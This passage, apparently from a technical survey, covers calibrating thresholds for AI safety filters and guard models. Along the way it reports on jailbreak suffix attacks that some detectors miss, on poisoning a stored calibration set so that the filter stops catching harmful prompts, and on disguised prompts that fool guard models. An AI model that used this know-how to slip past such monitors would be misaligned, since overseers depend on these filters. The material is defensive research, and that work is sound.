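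Such clusters also make the TPR very sensitive to which texts are in the threshold-setting sample. By contrast, some other detectors ranked the suffix attacks badly. The linear probe's AUROC for them on Llama-3 was 0.59, and changing the threshold cannot improve it.

At a budget of 1%, the highest average TPR of any internal detector was 41.6%, from the linear probe on Llama-3. MTK had a higher average AUROC on that model (0.962), but its average TPR was only 17.4%. Windowed perplexity performed poorly overall, but at this budget it caught every suffix attack on three of the four models, so it could complement the other detectors.

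#### The effect of the reference prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues also replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with ones that resembled the suffix attacks, then set the threshold again. On Llama-3, detection of the suffix attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average TPR for the other 11 families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, detection of the suffix attacks fell from 44% to 32%, and the average for the others fell from 47% to 10%. Adding examples of a missed attack can therefore make a detector worse, even at catching that attack, so a developer needs to measure every family again afterwards.

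All these attacks were published prompts from people who had no access to the detectors and didn't adapt to them, so a determined attacker would probably do better. The TPRs also count attack prompts whether or not they would have led to a harmful answer. In a manual check of 40 answers that an automated judge had rated harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. The low TPRs therefore don't directly measure how much harm a filter would have let through.

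### Drift after a model update

A threshold set on the right traffic can still become wrong when the protected model changes, because an update can shift a probe's scores for all texts at once. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes on public language models, set each threshold for an FPR of 1%, and applied the unchanged probes and thresholds to updated versions of the models.

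They studied 16 updates, two of them on two data sets, which gave 18 cases. Most updates in the first nine cases turned a base model into one that follows instructions, and the FPR at least doubled in eight of the nine. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the other nine cases, most of the models already followed instructions, and the FPR at least doubled in two cases and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

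The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 cases. This can happen when the logits of harmful and harmless inputs shift by the same amount. For the bell curves, adding 1.3 to every logit leaves the AUROC at 0.92 but raises the FPR at an unchanged threshold from 1% to 15%.

Drift can also make a filter too permissive, which is harder to notice because users don't complain about it. When Mistral-7B-Instruct moved from version 0.1 to 0.2, the FPR fell by about 95%, and the TPR fell from 74% to 37%.

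Shire and Kim tested a check that needs no new labels. After an update, the developer scores the stored harmless prompts again and estimates the new FPR from the mean and standard deviation of the scores, assuming they follow a bell curve. Across the layers they tested in the first group, the check flagged 92% of the cases where the FPR had doubled or halved and correctly cleared 90% of the others. A check based on the AUROC flagged 2% of the cases where the FPR had doubled or halved.

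Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average FPR back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the first group. This depends on the stored prompts being harmless. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A target FPR of 1% allows ten flags among 1,000 prompts, and the ten harmful prompts accounted for all ten. The stored set therefore needs the same protection as the classifier, including a record of who changes it.

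### What to monitor, and when to reset

A developer should measure the FPR again, and usually reset the threshold, after any change that can move the scores. Such changes include a new version of the protected model or the classifier, a different system prompt or chat format, and a new rule for smoothing or pooling token scores. A new product, language or typical text length changes the traffic, so the developer has to collect new harmless texts before measuring the FPR again.

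Between such changes, the share of live traffic that the filter flags is the easiest figure to watch. If the filter flags 0.1% of a million exchanges a day, chance moves the daily count of 1,000 flags by about 32 in either direction. A count of 1,100 is therefore a clear sign that something has changed, although weekdays, holidays and very active users also cause some variation.

The flag rate can't reveal attacks that the filter misses. To track those, the developer needs a labelled set of attacks from each known family and has to measure the TPR for each family regularly, at the threshold in use.

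New kinds of attack need another method. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built Persist-3, a monitor that compares the last ten attack prompts with every known attack source. It raises an alarm if even the best-matching source fits them poorly three times in a row, and from then on the system sends every prompt in that stream to a stricter check. Persist-3 detected 46% of unseen sources, and an alternative that used the stream's whole history detected 65%. Adding these monitors to existing detectors raised the share of originally successful jailbreaks that were caught by 7 to 10 percentage points. Qian and colleagues assume that the stream consists of attack prompts drawn independently from one source at a time, which isn't true of mixed traffic from many users.

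The flag rate can rise because of more false alarms or more attacks, so the developer should have people label a random sample of the recent flags before raising the threshold. If most are harmless, setting a new threshold from recent harmless traffic will bring false alarms back within budget. If many are harmful, the filter is catching more attacks, and a higher threshold would let some of them through.

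## Tuning several thresholds together by gradient descent

Sorting the scores finds the best single threshold in a fraction of a second, but many filters have several thresholds that affect one another. A filter with ten harm categories and 100 candidate values for each threshold has 10^20 combinations, which would take about 3,000 years to test at a billion per second.

If every category leads to its own decision with its own penalty for errors, a developer can set each threshold separately in only 1,000 trials, so the number of combinations alone isn't a reason to use gradients. The thresholds interact when a policy combines the categories into one decision. For example, a filter with nine categories might block a text if any score exceeds its threshold. If each category has an FPR of 0.1%, the filter's total FPR can be anywhere from 0.1%, when all nine flag the same harmless texts, to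 0.9%, when they never overlap. To keep the total at 0.1%, the developer has to divide ten false alarms per 10,000 harmless texts among the nine categories. The best division depends on how many harmful texts each category catches that the other eight miss.

A simple search adjusts one category's threshold at a time, finding its best value by sorting, and cycles through the categories until no single change helps. This search can stop before finding the best combination. When a filter is already at its false-alarm limit, lowering the weapons threshold alone would exceed the limit and raising the violence threshold alone would reduce recall, but doing both might catch more harmful texts. Gradient descent can make both changes in the same step.

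### The surrogate gradient

Pellegrini and Masquelier get around the missing derivative with a surrogate gradient. The forward pass uses the real step, so the decisions and the F1 score are exact. In the backward pass, the slope of a sigmoid replaces step′(z − t):

aσ(a(z − t)) · σ(−a(z − t))

Soft counts use the smooth curve in both passes and so give the exact gradient of a slightly wrong measure, whereas a surrogate gradient approximates the gradient of the right one.

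The method is a form of the straight-through estimator, which uses the actual step function in the forward pass and a substitute slope in the backward pass. *Beyond a Single Sign* (2026) applies it to learnable thresholds inside neural networks with two-valued activations. The slope for the threshold is the negative of the slope for the score, because raising the threshold has the same effect as lowering the score.

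The simplest straight-through estimator uses a slope of 1 everywhere, which doesn't work for thresholds. With 100 harmful texts, 10,000 harmless ones and both kinds of error counted equally, the estimated derivative of the total loss is 100 − 10,000 = −9,900 at every t, so training would raise the threshold forever. The sigmoid's slope avoids this by giving most of the weight to texts near the threshold.

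#### How wrong the slope is

For a plain count of errors, the surrogate gradient equals the gradient of the smoothed count, so it has the same bias as the kernel density estimate from the first section. This bias comes from including texts too far from the threshold. The sigmoid's slope can also be understood as an average of finite differences with many step sizes. *Energy Efficient Training of SNN using Local Zeroth Order Method* (2023) derives a distribution of random perturbations that reproduces this slope on average.

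For F1 and policies that combine categories, the surrogate gradient multiplies real decisions by smooth slopes. With several thresholds, the result is generally not the gradient of any function, and even a very small step may not improve the measure. With unlimited data, the bias disappears as the slope a grows, but with a finite sample, a steep slope leaves too few texts near each threshold. The forward pass already computes the real measure, so checking it after every step is a practical safeguard.

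### One update by hand

The whole method fits in five steps:

1. Score every tuning text once with the trained classifier, and choose starting thresholds.
2. Apply the real step to get the decisions, and compute the measure.
3. Work out how much the measure would change if each decision rose slightly from its value of 0 or 1.
4. Multiply each of these effects by the negative of the sigmoid's slope, and add up the products for each threshold.
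5. Move every threshold in the direction that improves the measure, and return to step 2. At the end, keep the thresholds with the best real measure.

This example uses the five texts from the first section to show one update for F1, with t = 1.0 and a = 2. The classifier catches one of the two harmful texts and raises one false alarm, so F1 is 0.5.

| Text | Logit | Decision | Effect of the decision on F1 | Slope | Contribution to the gradient |
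|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −1.0 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.04 | +0.004 |
| Harmless | 0.2 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.28 | +0.035 |
| Harmless | 1.4 | 1 | −0.125 | 0.43 | +0.053 |
| Harmful | 0.8 | 0 | +0.375 | 0.48 | −0.180 |
| Harmful | 2.5 | 1 | +0.375 | 0.09 | −0.034 |

The contributions add up to about −0.12, so F1 should rise as the threshold falls. With a step size of 2, the threshold moves from 1.0 to 0.76. The harmful text with a score of 0.8 is now above the threshold, and F1 rises to 0.8, the highest value possible for these texts.

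The result depends on the slope and the starting point. With a = 10 and small steps, a threshold that starts at 1.0 settles near 0.5, where F1 is 0.8. A threshold that starts at 1.3 is closest to the harmless text at 1.4, so it moves up and settles near 1.9, where F1 is 0.67.

### 527 thresholds for sound tags

Pellegrini and Masquelier built their method, SGLThresh, for networks that tag recordings with the sounds they contain, such as speech or a cat's meow. Each tag has its own threshold. They measured performance with micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all tags and recordings before computing F1. They tuned the thresholds on recordings the networks had not trained on, and used all of these recordings for every update because small batches gave worse results.

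On AudioSet, a collection with 527 tags, SGLThresh reached an F1 of 54.9% on fresh recordings, compared with 50.7% for one default threshold. Tuning took 1.5 seconds on a GPU or 3 seconds on a CPU. A search that repeatedly narrowed the range of candidate values took 9 hours and reached 53.5%. A method that estimated the gradient by finite differences took 5 days and reached 52.1%.

The speed difference is due more to the rival programs than to gradients. Pellegrini and Masquelier acknowledge that the available finite-difference program is very inefficient. Micro-F1 can also be maximised without gradients. For a fixed value F, a program can choose each tag's threshold separately, by sorting, to maximise 2 · TP − F · flags, where "flags" is the number of recordings that receive the tag. It then computes the micro-F1 of the chosen thresholds, uses it as the new F and repeats. Micro-F1 rises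 with every round until it reaches the highest value possible on the tuning data. Gradients are more useful for measures that can't be maximised one tag at a time.

The improvement was also smaller on fresh recordings. SGLThresh's F1 on the AudioSet tuning recordings was 56.7%, 1.8 points higher than on the fresh ones. The gains over the default threshold show this drop more clearly than the F1 scores do, because the tuning and fresh recordings weren't always equally difficult.

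| Data set | Thresholds | Tuning recordings | Gain on tuning recordings | Gain on fresh recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCASE 2017 | 17 | 488 | 8.0 points | 3.0 points |
| DCASE 2019 | 10 | 1,122 | 2.8 points | 1.7 points |
| AudioSet | 527 | about 15,000 | 6.0 points | 4.2 points |

On DCASE 2017, well over half of the gain from tuning was lost on fresh recordings, even though F1 with the tuned thresholds was slightly higher there (62.0%) than on the tuning recordings (61.8%). F1 with the default threshold was 5.2 points higher on the fresh recordings, so the small rise in the tuned F1 doesn't rule out overfitting.

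### Moderation policies as arithmetic

*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2022) applied surrogate gradients to content moderation. Social media platforms often buy scores from an outside service for narrow categories, such as weapons or rude gestures, and combine them according to their own rules. When the rules change, the platform can retune the thresholds without retraining a model.

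A platform for children might remove images that show children together with weapons or violence, which is the policy

children AND (weapons OR violence)

To train through a policy like this, Son and colleagues turn its logic into arithmetic on decisions of 0 and 1.

| Policy | Arithmetic | Slope with respect to A |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | A · B | B |
| A OR B | 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B) | 1 − B |
| NOT A | 1 − A | −1 |

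The last column shows which texts influence a threshold. Under OR, category A's threshold receives a gradient only from texts that B doesn't flag, since A's decision makes no difference to texts that B flags. Under AND, it receives a gradient only from texts that B flags.

Each category should appear only once in the formula. The policies "(A AND B) OR (A AND C)" and "A AND (B OR C)" always give the same decision, but their slopes differ. If A, B and C all equal 1, setting A to 0 would change the decision, yet the longer formula has a slope of 0 with respect to A. The shorter one correctly has a slope of 1.

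#### Rank scores and a window that adjusts itself

The method, called TruSThresh, makes two changes to SGLThresh. It first replaces each score with its rank among the tuning texts, divided by the number of texts. A threshold of 0.99 then flags the top 1% in any category, however the raw scores are distributed. Afterwards the program converts the thresholds back to raw scores.

It also replaces the sigmoid with a piece of a sine curve. At a distance u from the threshold, the slope is

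(π/4w) · cos(πu/2w) for |u| ≤ w, and 0 otherwise

Texts outside this window have no influence. The width w starts at 0.1, so the window covers 20% of the tuning texts when the threshold is far enough from 0 and 1. Training then adjusts a separate width for each category. SGLThresh also trains its slope a, but at the usual starting value of 50 the derivative with respect to a is at most about 0.0045, so the slope hardly changes.

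The aim is the highest recall at a required precision P. The loss is

−recall + α · max(P − precision, 0)

where α sets the penalty for missing the target. With α = 8, a shortfall of one percentage point in precision costs as much as eight points of recall. If the last point of precision costs more recall than that, the lowest loss lies short of the target, and the developer has to raise α.

### What the moderation tests measured

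Son and colleagues tested automatic removal and automatic clearance on UnSmile, a Korean hate-speech data set with nine categories. Automatic removal takes down a post if any category's score exceeds its threshold. Automatic clearance lets a post skip human review if all nine scores are below their thresholds. In the clearance task, a "positive" is a harmless post, so recall is the share of harmless posts that skip review, and precision is the share of posts that skip review that are harmless.

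The table gives recall in percent. For the two gradient methods, it shows the best recall from three values of α. A dash means the method missed the required precision.

| Task and precision | Purpose-trained model | Default 0.5 | Greedy search | SGLThresh | TruSThresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, 90% | 90.7 | 90.7 | 67.3 | 94.3 | 94.4 |
| Removal, 95% | 86.9 | – | 48.8 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| Removal, 97.5% | 78.6 | – | 32.2 | 71.5 | 74.5 |
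| Clearance, 90% | 27.6 | – | – | 22.5 | 30.8 |
| Clearance, 95% | 16.8 | – | – | 6.3 | 16.8 |
| Clearance, 97.5% | 2.4 | – | – | 4.8 | 14.4 |

For removal at 90% precision, the default threshold did as well as a model trained specifically for the policy, and the two gradient methods were nearly tied. The policy-specific model was better at the stricter removal targets and equalled TruSThresh for clearance at 95%. TruSThresh clearly beat every other method only for clearance at 97.5%. The choice of α also matters. With α = 8, TruSThresh missed the 97.5% target for removal and SGLThresh missed every clearance target.

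The clearance result at 97.5% also depends on very few posts. With α = 32, TruSThresh had a recall of 13.5% and a precision of 97.67%, which is consistent with clearing 126 harmless posts and 3 harmful ones. Clearing one more harmful post would have put precision below the target. With so few posts, the true precision could plausibly be as low as 93%. Son and colleagues don't describe a separate test set, so they probably evaluated the thresholds on the same posts they used to tune them.

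The ablation, run on the clearance task with α = 32, indicates that ranking the scores matters much more than the sine window. The figures are again recall in percent.

| Required precision | SGLThresh | SGLThresh with ranked scores | TruSThresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22.5 | 25.8 | 26.3 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 14.8 | 16.8 |
| 97.5% | 1.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

When Son and colleagues removed the ranking from TruSThresh, it identified no harmless posts at the 97.5% target. When they kept the ranking but fixed the window width, its recall was 11.0%.

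They also tested the method offline on 23,596 moderated samples from Azar, a live video platform, with ten categories and a policy written by moderation experts. At 98.5% precision, TruSThresh had 5.6% higher recall than SGLThresh and 6.5% higher recall than thresholds set by the experts. These are relative gains, so a recall of 60% under the experts' thresholds would have become about 64%. The actual recall is confidential. SGLThresh couldn't reach precision targets above 98.5%.

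The gradient methods weren't always better than a simple search on ordinary F1. In Son and colleagues' run on DCASE 2017, greedy search reached 0.636 and SGLThresh 0.627. On a set of legal texts with 746 labels, SGLThresh did much better, with 0.641 against 0.593.

### Cascades have thresholds that interact too

A cascade has at least two thresholds: one determines which texts go to the costlier classifier, and another determines which texts the system finally flags. Lowering the first usually catches more harmful texts but uses more computation, so the developer has to include that cost. If the first classifier costs c₁ per text, the second costs c₂ and a share e of traffic reaches the second, the average cost is

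c₁ + e · c₂

In the early cascade of Cunningham and colleagues, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. With c₂ = 1, the total compute is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Halving the escalations would have saved only about 12%. The final system's first stage is a probe, which uses almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The total is about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier total, and halving the escalations would nearly halve it.

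The final system flags an escalated exchange when a mixture of the two logits exceeds a threshold:

0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Since it flagged 0.05% of traffic, fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges led to a flag.

Cunningham and colleagues don't describe tuning these thresholds by gradient descent. In the early cascade, they set the second threshold so that the second classifier alone flagged 0.1% of WildChat. They set the first threshold so that the first classifier escalated the vast majority of their internal attack examples. Setting the second threshold this way is a cautious way to control false alarms, because a system that flags only when both stages agree can't raise more false alarms than the second stage would alone.

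A developer can fit the mixing weights by logistic regression on held-out texts, without a surrogate gradient, because the mixture changes smoothly with the weights. In their ablation, Cunningham and colleagues instead chose the weights that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test data, which makes the result look better than it should. This bias is probably small for the combination of probe and classifier, since equal weights did almost as well.

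#### An exact search for two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues set both thresholds of their cascade on the probe's logit. The system passes texts below the lower threshold, flags texts above the upper one and sends those in between to a Gemini model, whose classification is final. An exact method finds the best pair of thresholds without gradients.

The method starts by sending every text to Gemini. It then calculates separately how the error changes if the probe passes the k texts with the lowest logits and if it flags the k texts with the highest. These changes add up because they affect different texts. Suppose six texts, from lowest to highest logit, are harmless, harmless, harmful, harmless, harmful and harmful, and Gemini's only error is to flag the second. Letting the probe pass the lowest two removes that error, and letting it flag the highest two adds none, so the cascade makes no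 errors and sends only the middle two texts to Gemini.

On real data, the program first takes the savings that add the least error per avoided Gemini call, from either end. Most of the running time goes to sorting, so the program can handle a million texts. The system can also reach a cost between those of two threshold pairs by using one pair for a random share of the traffic and the other pair for the rest.

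In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. The uncertainty ranges of most operating points overlap, so the ranking of the cascades is less certain than the cost saving.

#### Newer filters still search

More recent filters also choose their thresholds by search. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) use gradients only to train a second probe, which they use to choose which texts to escalate to a model that needs more compute. The second probe predicts how much more probability that model will give to the correct label than the safety probe does. It can identify texts on which the safety probe is confidently wrong, which escalation based on the safety probe's uncertainty would miss. In one example, the safety probe misjudged a conversation about damaging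 someone's car, and only escalation based on the second probe caught it.

The escalation threshold comes from a grid of 100 values. Given a limit on the share of escalated texts, the program tests the values in order, starting with the most cautious, until one fails to meet the limit. It then picks the accepted value with the best safety performance. With 90% confidence, the true escalation rate stays within the limit. When the limit was 35%, the method's accuracy was 2.8 points higher than an uncertainty-based cascade's. The comparison used four fairly small, balanced data sets, so it provides little evidence about traffic in which harmful texts are rare.

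*Send a SCOUT First* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, tries a range of values for a single escalation threshold and picks one that meets a limit on delay or on successful attacks. *FlexGuard* (2026) gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100. It uses preset thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies, or picks the threshold with the best F1 on labelled texts. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found that using one threshold for a whole answer is simple and effective, and leaves separate thresholds for each step to future work.

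No safety filter published since TruSThresh appears to tune its thresholds by gradient descent. That makes sense for filters with one or two thresholds, since a sweep can tune those exactly. Some guard models return only a written label, so they have no threshold to tune. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) avoids this limitation by using the probability of the verdict token.

### Signs of a failed run

A gradient-based run can finish without an error and still produce bad thresholds. Most problems are visible in a log of each threshold, its gradient and the number of texts that score near it.

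| Problem | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Empty window | The gradient is exactly 0 and the threshold never moves | Widen the window or add texts |
| Slope too steep | The gradient is tiny, with occasional large jumps | Lower a or rescale the scores |
| Bad starting point | Different starts give different real results | Try several and keep the best |
| Rare category | The gain disappears on fresh texts | Share one threshold among rare categories |
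| Weak penalty | Precision settles just below its target | Raise α |

*Bridging the Gap* notes that when scores range from 0 to 1, a sigmoid approximates the step poorly if the threshold is close to either end. With a = 50 and a threshold of 0.01 on the sigmoid score, a text with a score of 0 still has 94% of the influence of a text exactly at the threshold, so thousands of obviously harmless texts count as borderline. Using logits avoids this by spreading out the extreme scores. *Stabilizing Direct Training of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) makes the same general point about learnable thresholds in networks that imitate nerve cells: the scaling determines both where the gradient is non-zero and how large it is.

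Ranked scores have a different weakness at strict thresholds. For an FPR of 0.1%, the threshold lies near the 99.9th percentile of harmless texts, but a window of width 0.1 reaches down to about the 90th. Nearly all the texts in that window are far from causing a false alarm. A suitable width would be closer to 0.001, which covers only about 20 texts in a sample of 10,000.

Policies can also block the gradient. TruSThresh starts every threshold at a rank of 0.5. If the nine categories were independent, only 0.4% of texts would score below the threshold in all eight other categories, so an OR policy would leave about 15 of UnSmile's 3,737 test posts to tune any one threshold. Real categories overlap, which raises this share, but starting at a rank of 0.9 would raise the share to 43% even if the categories were independent.

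It is also worth checking that changing the threshold affects the results, because otherwise no tuning method can help much. When *SEA-SafeguardBench* varied the threshold for Gemma 3 27B, a general model used as a guard without further training, the model's results hardly changed.

### The final check with real steps

After tuning, the developer should freeze the thresholds and measure the whole policy on fresh texts with the real step function. Measuring each category separately isn't enough, because the total FPR depends on how much the categories' false alarms overlap. In a cascade, the developer should also measure the escalation rate, since a change in traffic can increase the compute used without changing the flag rate.

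If the total FPR is slightly off, there is no need to tune all the thresholds again. For an OR policy, subtract each category's threshold from its score and take the largest difference:

M = max(z₁ − t₁, …, z₉ − t₉)

The filter flags a text when M is above 0. For AND, M is the smallest difference instead of the largest, and a policy that mixes AND and OR can combine minimums and maximums in the same way. Because M is a single score, the developer can replace the 0 with a threshold computed from harmless texts that were not used in the tuning. The finite-sample guarantees for a single threshold then apply to the whole policy.

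## Effects on robustness to deliberate evasion

The guarantees for thresholds assume that new texts come from the same source as the sample. People who want to get a harmful request past the filter break this assumption by deliberately changing the text until the filter lets it through. The zero-one loss does not measure this risk, because the loss on a harmful text is zero if the filter catches the one version in the test set.

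The adversarial zero-one loss is 1 if the classifier gets any allowed version of a text wrong, including the original, and 0 otherwise. Let m_low be the lowest margin among these versions. The loss is 1 exactly when m_low is 0 or less.

Most of the theory assumes that an attacker can make any change up to a size ε, measured as a distance between vectors. This suits images, where a small change to every pixel is invisible. For text, the natural set of allowed changes is every rewording that keeps the meaning, which nobody can enumerate. The theory fits probes somewhat better because they take vectors as input, but an attacker can only produce activations that result from some text. The standard definition of robustness also lets the attacker alter harmless texts, although few people try to get a harmless request blocked.

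### Toss-up texts and convex losses

The obvious surrogate is the highest loss over the allowed changes, which equals φ(m_low) for any loss φ that never rises with the margin. In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) proved that convex losses and their worst-case versions don't meet a condition necessary for consistency. The result for convex losses covers linear scores with a constant term, including linear probes, and the result for the worst-case versions covers networks with one hidden layer.

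The difficulty comes from texts that are as likely to be harmful as harmless. Any decision about such a text is wrong half the time. An attacker can't make this worse if every version of the text gets the same decision, so the logit should stay well away from 0. The table gives the average loss on such a text at different logits.

| Loss | Logit 0 | Logit ±1 | Logit ±3 | Very large logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
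| Logistic | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1.55 | unlimited |
| Sigmoid | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Ramp of width 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When an input is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, the average logistic loss, like that of every convex loss, is lowest at a logit of 0, where a tiny change to the text can flip the decision. As an extreme example, suppose harmful and harmless inputs are equally common and both spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε, and an attacker can move any input by up to ε. A classifier gives the centre a logit of −0.01 and every other point +0.01. The attacker can reach both signs from any point, so the adversarial error is 100%, while flagging everything would give 50%. Yet the classifier's worst-case logistic loss is 0.698, almost the minimum of 0.693.

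The shifted sigmoid, σ(1 − m), and the ramp, which falls linearly from 1 at margin 0 to 0 at margin ρ, both push the logits of toss-up texts away from 0. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) shows that a loss is consistent under attack for every data distribution if and only if its average on a toss-up text is lower at some other logit than at 0. The plain sigmoid loss fails this condition because its average is the same at every logit.

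This condition assumes that the classifier can be any function. For linear models, Awasthi and colleagues proved that no continuous loss of the margin is consistent without assumptions about the data, which contradicted an earlier published claim. The ramp is consistent under some conditions, mainly that a model in the set reaches the lowest possible loss. If a linear score has weights of length 1 and the ramp's width ρ is smaller than ε, some texts have a loss of 0 even though an allowed change would flip their classification.

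Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) object in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that such proofs count a logit of exactly 0 as wrong for both classes, which makes convex losses fail even without an attacker. But they show that convex losses still fail under attack when 0 is assigned to one class, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the convention.

### When the usual losses are good enough

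Later work shows that the failure is rarer than these theorems suggest. Frank (2024) proved in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that, for data with a probability density, a typical convex loss is consistent under attack exactly when the best robust classifier is essentially unique. For two equally common classes that follow normal distributions with the same variance, that classifier is essentially unique as long as ε is less than half the distance between the means.

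For the two bell curves used earlier, with means 0 and 2, the limit is a logit shift of 1. An attacker can then move the harmful scores down by 1 and the harmless ones up by 1, so the curves coincide and every text is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. Meunier and colleagues cover the opposite case, in which some classifier withstands every allowed change. Any loss that is consistent without an attacker is then also consistent when there is one.

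In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Frank (2025) gives the first bounds on how quickly adversarial error falls for the losses most common in adversarial training. For losses that meet the exact condition, the excess adversarial error is at most the excess loss divided by a constant. That constant is the loss at logit 0 minus the lowest average loss possible on a text equally likely to belong to either class, so an excess loss of 0.01 allows at most 2 percentage points of excess adversarial error with the ramp and 4.3 with the sigmoid shifted by 1. In *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) added a smooth term to losses of the cross-entropy type. They proved guarantees for the resulting losses and report that these outperformed the best methods of the time, including in accuracy on unaltered inputs.

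None of this is a strong reason to train a guard model with a shifted sigmoid loss. Like the plain sigmoid loss, it does almost nothing to help the model catch harmful texts that look thoroughly harmless, which are the texts attackers try to write.

### Distance to the threshold

The threshold affects robustness more directly than the choice of surrogate does. Suppose the logit changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. A change of size s can then lower it by at most L·s, so a flagged text stays flagged under any change smaller than

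(z − t)/L

With z = 3 and L = 2, a threshold of 1 gives a distance of 1, and a threshold of 2 gives a distance of 0.5. A developer who raises the threshold to spare harmless users therefore also shortens the protective distance for every text the filter still catches.

The bell curves show how much this can cost. The table assumes that attackers can lower every harmful logit by 0.5.

| FPR | Threshold t | TPR, no attack | TPR under attack | Share of catches lost |
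|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 76% | 59% | 23% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 20% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% | 6% | 59% |

The attack moves the mean of the harmful scores from 2 to 1.5. Whether the best threshold then falls or rises depends on r, the ratio of harmless to harmful texts, weighted by how serious each type of error is. At r = 1, it falls from 1 to 0.75. At r = 100, it rises from 3.30 to 3.82, because too few harmful texts now score just above 3.30 to justify the false flags. At that higher threshold, the filter catches only about 1% of the attacks. When harmful texts are rare, a developer needs a score that separates the two groups better under attack.

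Multiplying every logit and the threshold by 10 also multiplies L by 10, so the guaranteed distance stays the same. For a linear probe, L is the length of the weight vector and the distance is exact, but only in activation space. For a whole language model, any L that holds for every input is usually so large that the guaranteed distance is close to 0. The formula is still a good guide to the direction of the trade-off.

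### Why a flat gradient is not robustness

Some robustness tests follow the gradient of the classifier's output to look for input changes that would flip a decision. If the output is a yes-or-no decision, the gradient is 0, which is also why training through the threshold step fails. The test then finds nothing, even though the decision may be easy to flip.

A sigmoid score can have the same problem. In 32-bit arithmetic, a logit of 20 gives a score of exactly 1 and a computed slope of exactly 0. If a classifier has its threshold at logit 0, a copy that multiplies every logit by 10 makes the same decision on every possible text. But for a text with an original logit of 3, the slope of the score with respect to that logit is 0.045 in the original classifier and about 10⁻¹² in the copy, so a gradient-based test could make the copy look far more robust.

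Developers should therefore run such tests on z − t, before any sigmoid or step. They also need tests that don't use gradients, such as rewording by people or other language models. Developers can check the test itself by allowing larger and larger changes. The share of flipped decisions should approach 100%, and if it stays near 0 even when the changes are unlimited, the test is broken. A fixed set of published attacks can't replace these tests, since nobody adapted those attacks to the filter.

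### Adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss by alternating two steps. It first searches the allowed versions of each training text for the one with the highest loss, then updates the weights by gradient descent on that version, keeping the original label.

TRADES, a 2019 method for image classifiers, divides the adversarial error into two parts. The ordinary error is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong without an attack, and the boundary error is the share it gets right but would get wrong after an allowed change. For the two bell curves with equal classes, a threshold of 1 and shifts of up to 0.5 in either direction, the ordinary error is 16% and the boundary error is 15%, for a total of 31%. TRADES trains on the ordinary loss plus a penalty for how much an allowed change can move the output. The developer chooses how much ordinary accuracy to give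 up for stability by setting the weight of the penalty.

Prompts that evade a text classifier are hard to search for because words don't change by small amounts. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a guard model, starting from Qwen3Guard, on prompts found by an attacking program instead of by gradients. The program writes disguised versions of each prompt until the guard misclassifies one or the program reaches a set number of attempts. It disguises harmless prompts as well as harmful ones so that the guard doesn't learn to treat an elaborate format as a sign of harm. Because the search stops at the first failure, it may miss the worst one, and the guard only learns from the kinds of change that the program can produce.

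*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) measured the downsides of such training. It used BERT, a small, older language model, to detect toxic comments in the Jigsaw data set.

| Method | Accuracy, original comments | Accuracy, altered comments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Gradient-based adversarial training | 95.0% | 42.7% |
| Altered comments added to the training data | 88.7% | 65.8% |
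| Two attention heads switched off, no retraining | 94.7% | 66.0% |

Adding altered comments to the training data lowered ordinary accuracy by 6.1 percentage points, and by 10.9 points for RoBERTa, a similar model. Most comments in this data set are harmless, so much of the loss probably consists of false alarms, too many for a filter with a false-alarm limit of 0.1%. The gradient-based method has better results in the table, but the paper also describes it as collapsing on Jigsaw, so its gain isn't dependable. On ToxiGen, another data set, adding altered comments worked best and switching off attention heads worst, so a developer can't assume that the best method for one data set will be the best for another.

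Training on known attacks doesn't guarantee protection against new ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and only 33.8% on new ones. All ten models did substantially worse on the new prompts. Young suspects the guards had trained on some of the benchmark prompts. The new prompts may also have been harder, and there were only about 145 of them, judging by Qwen3Guard's accuracy figures.

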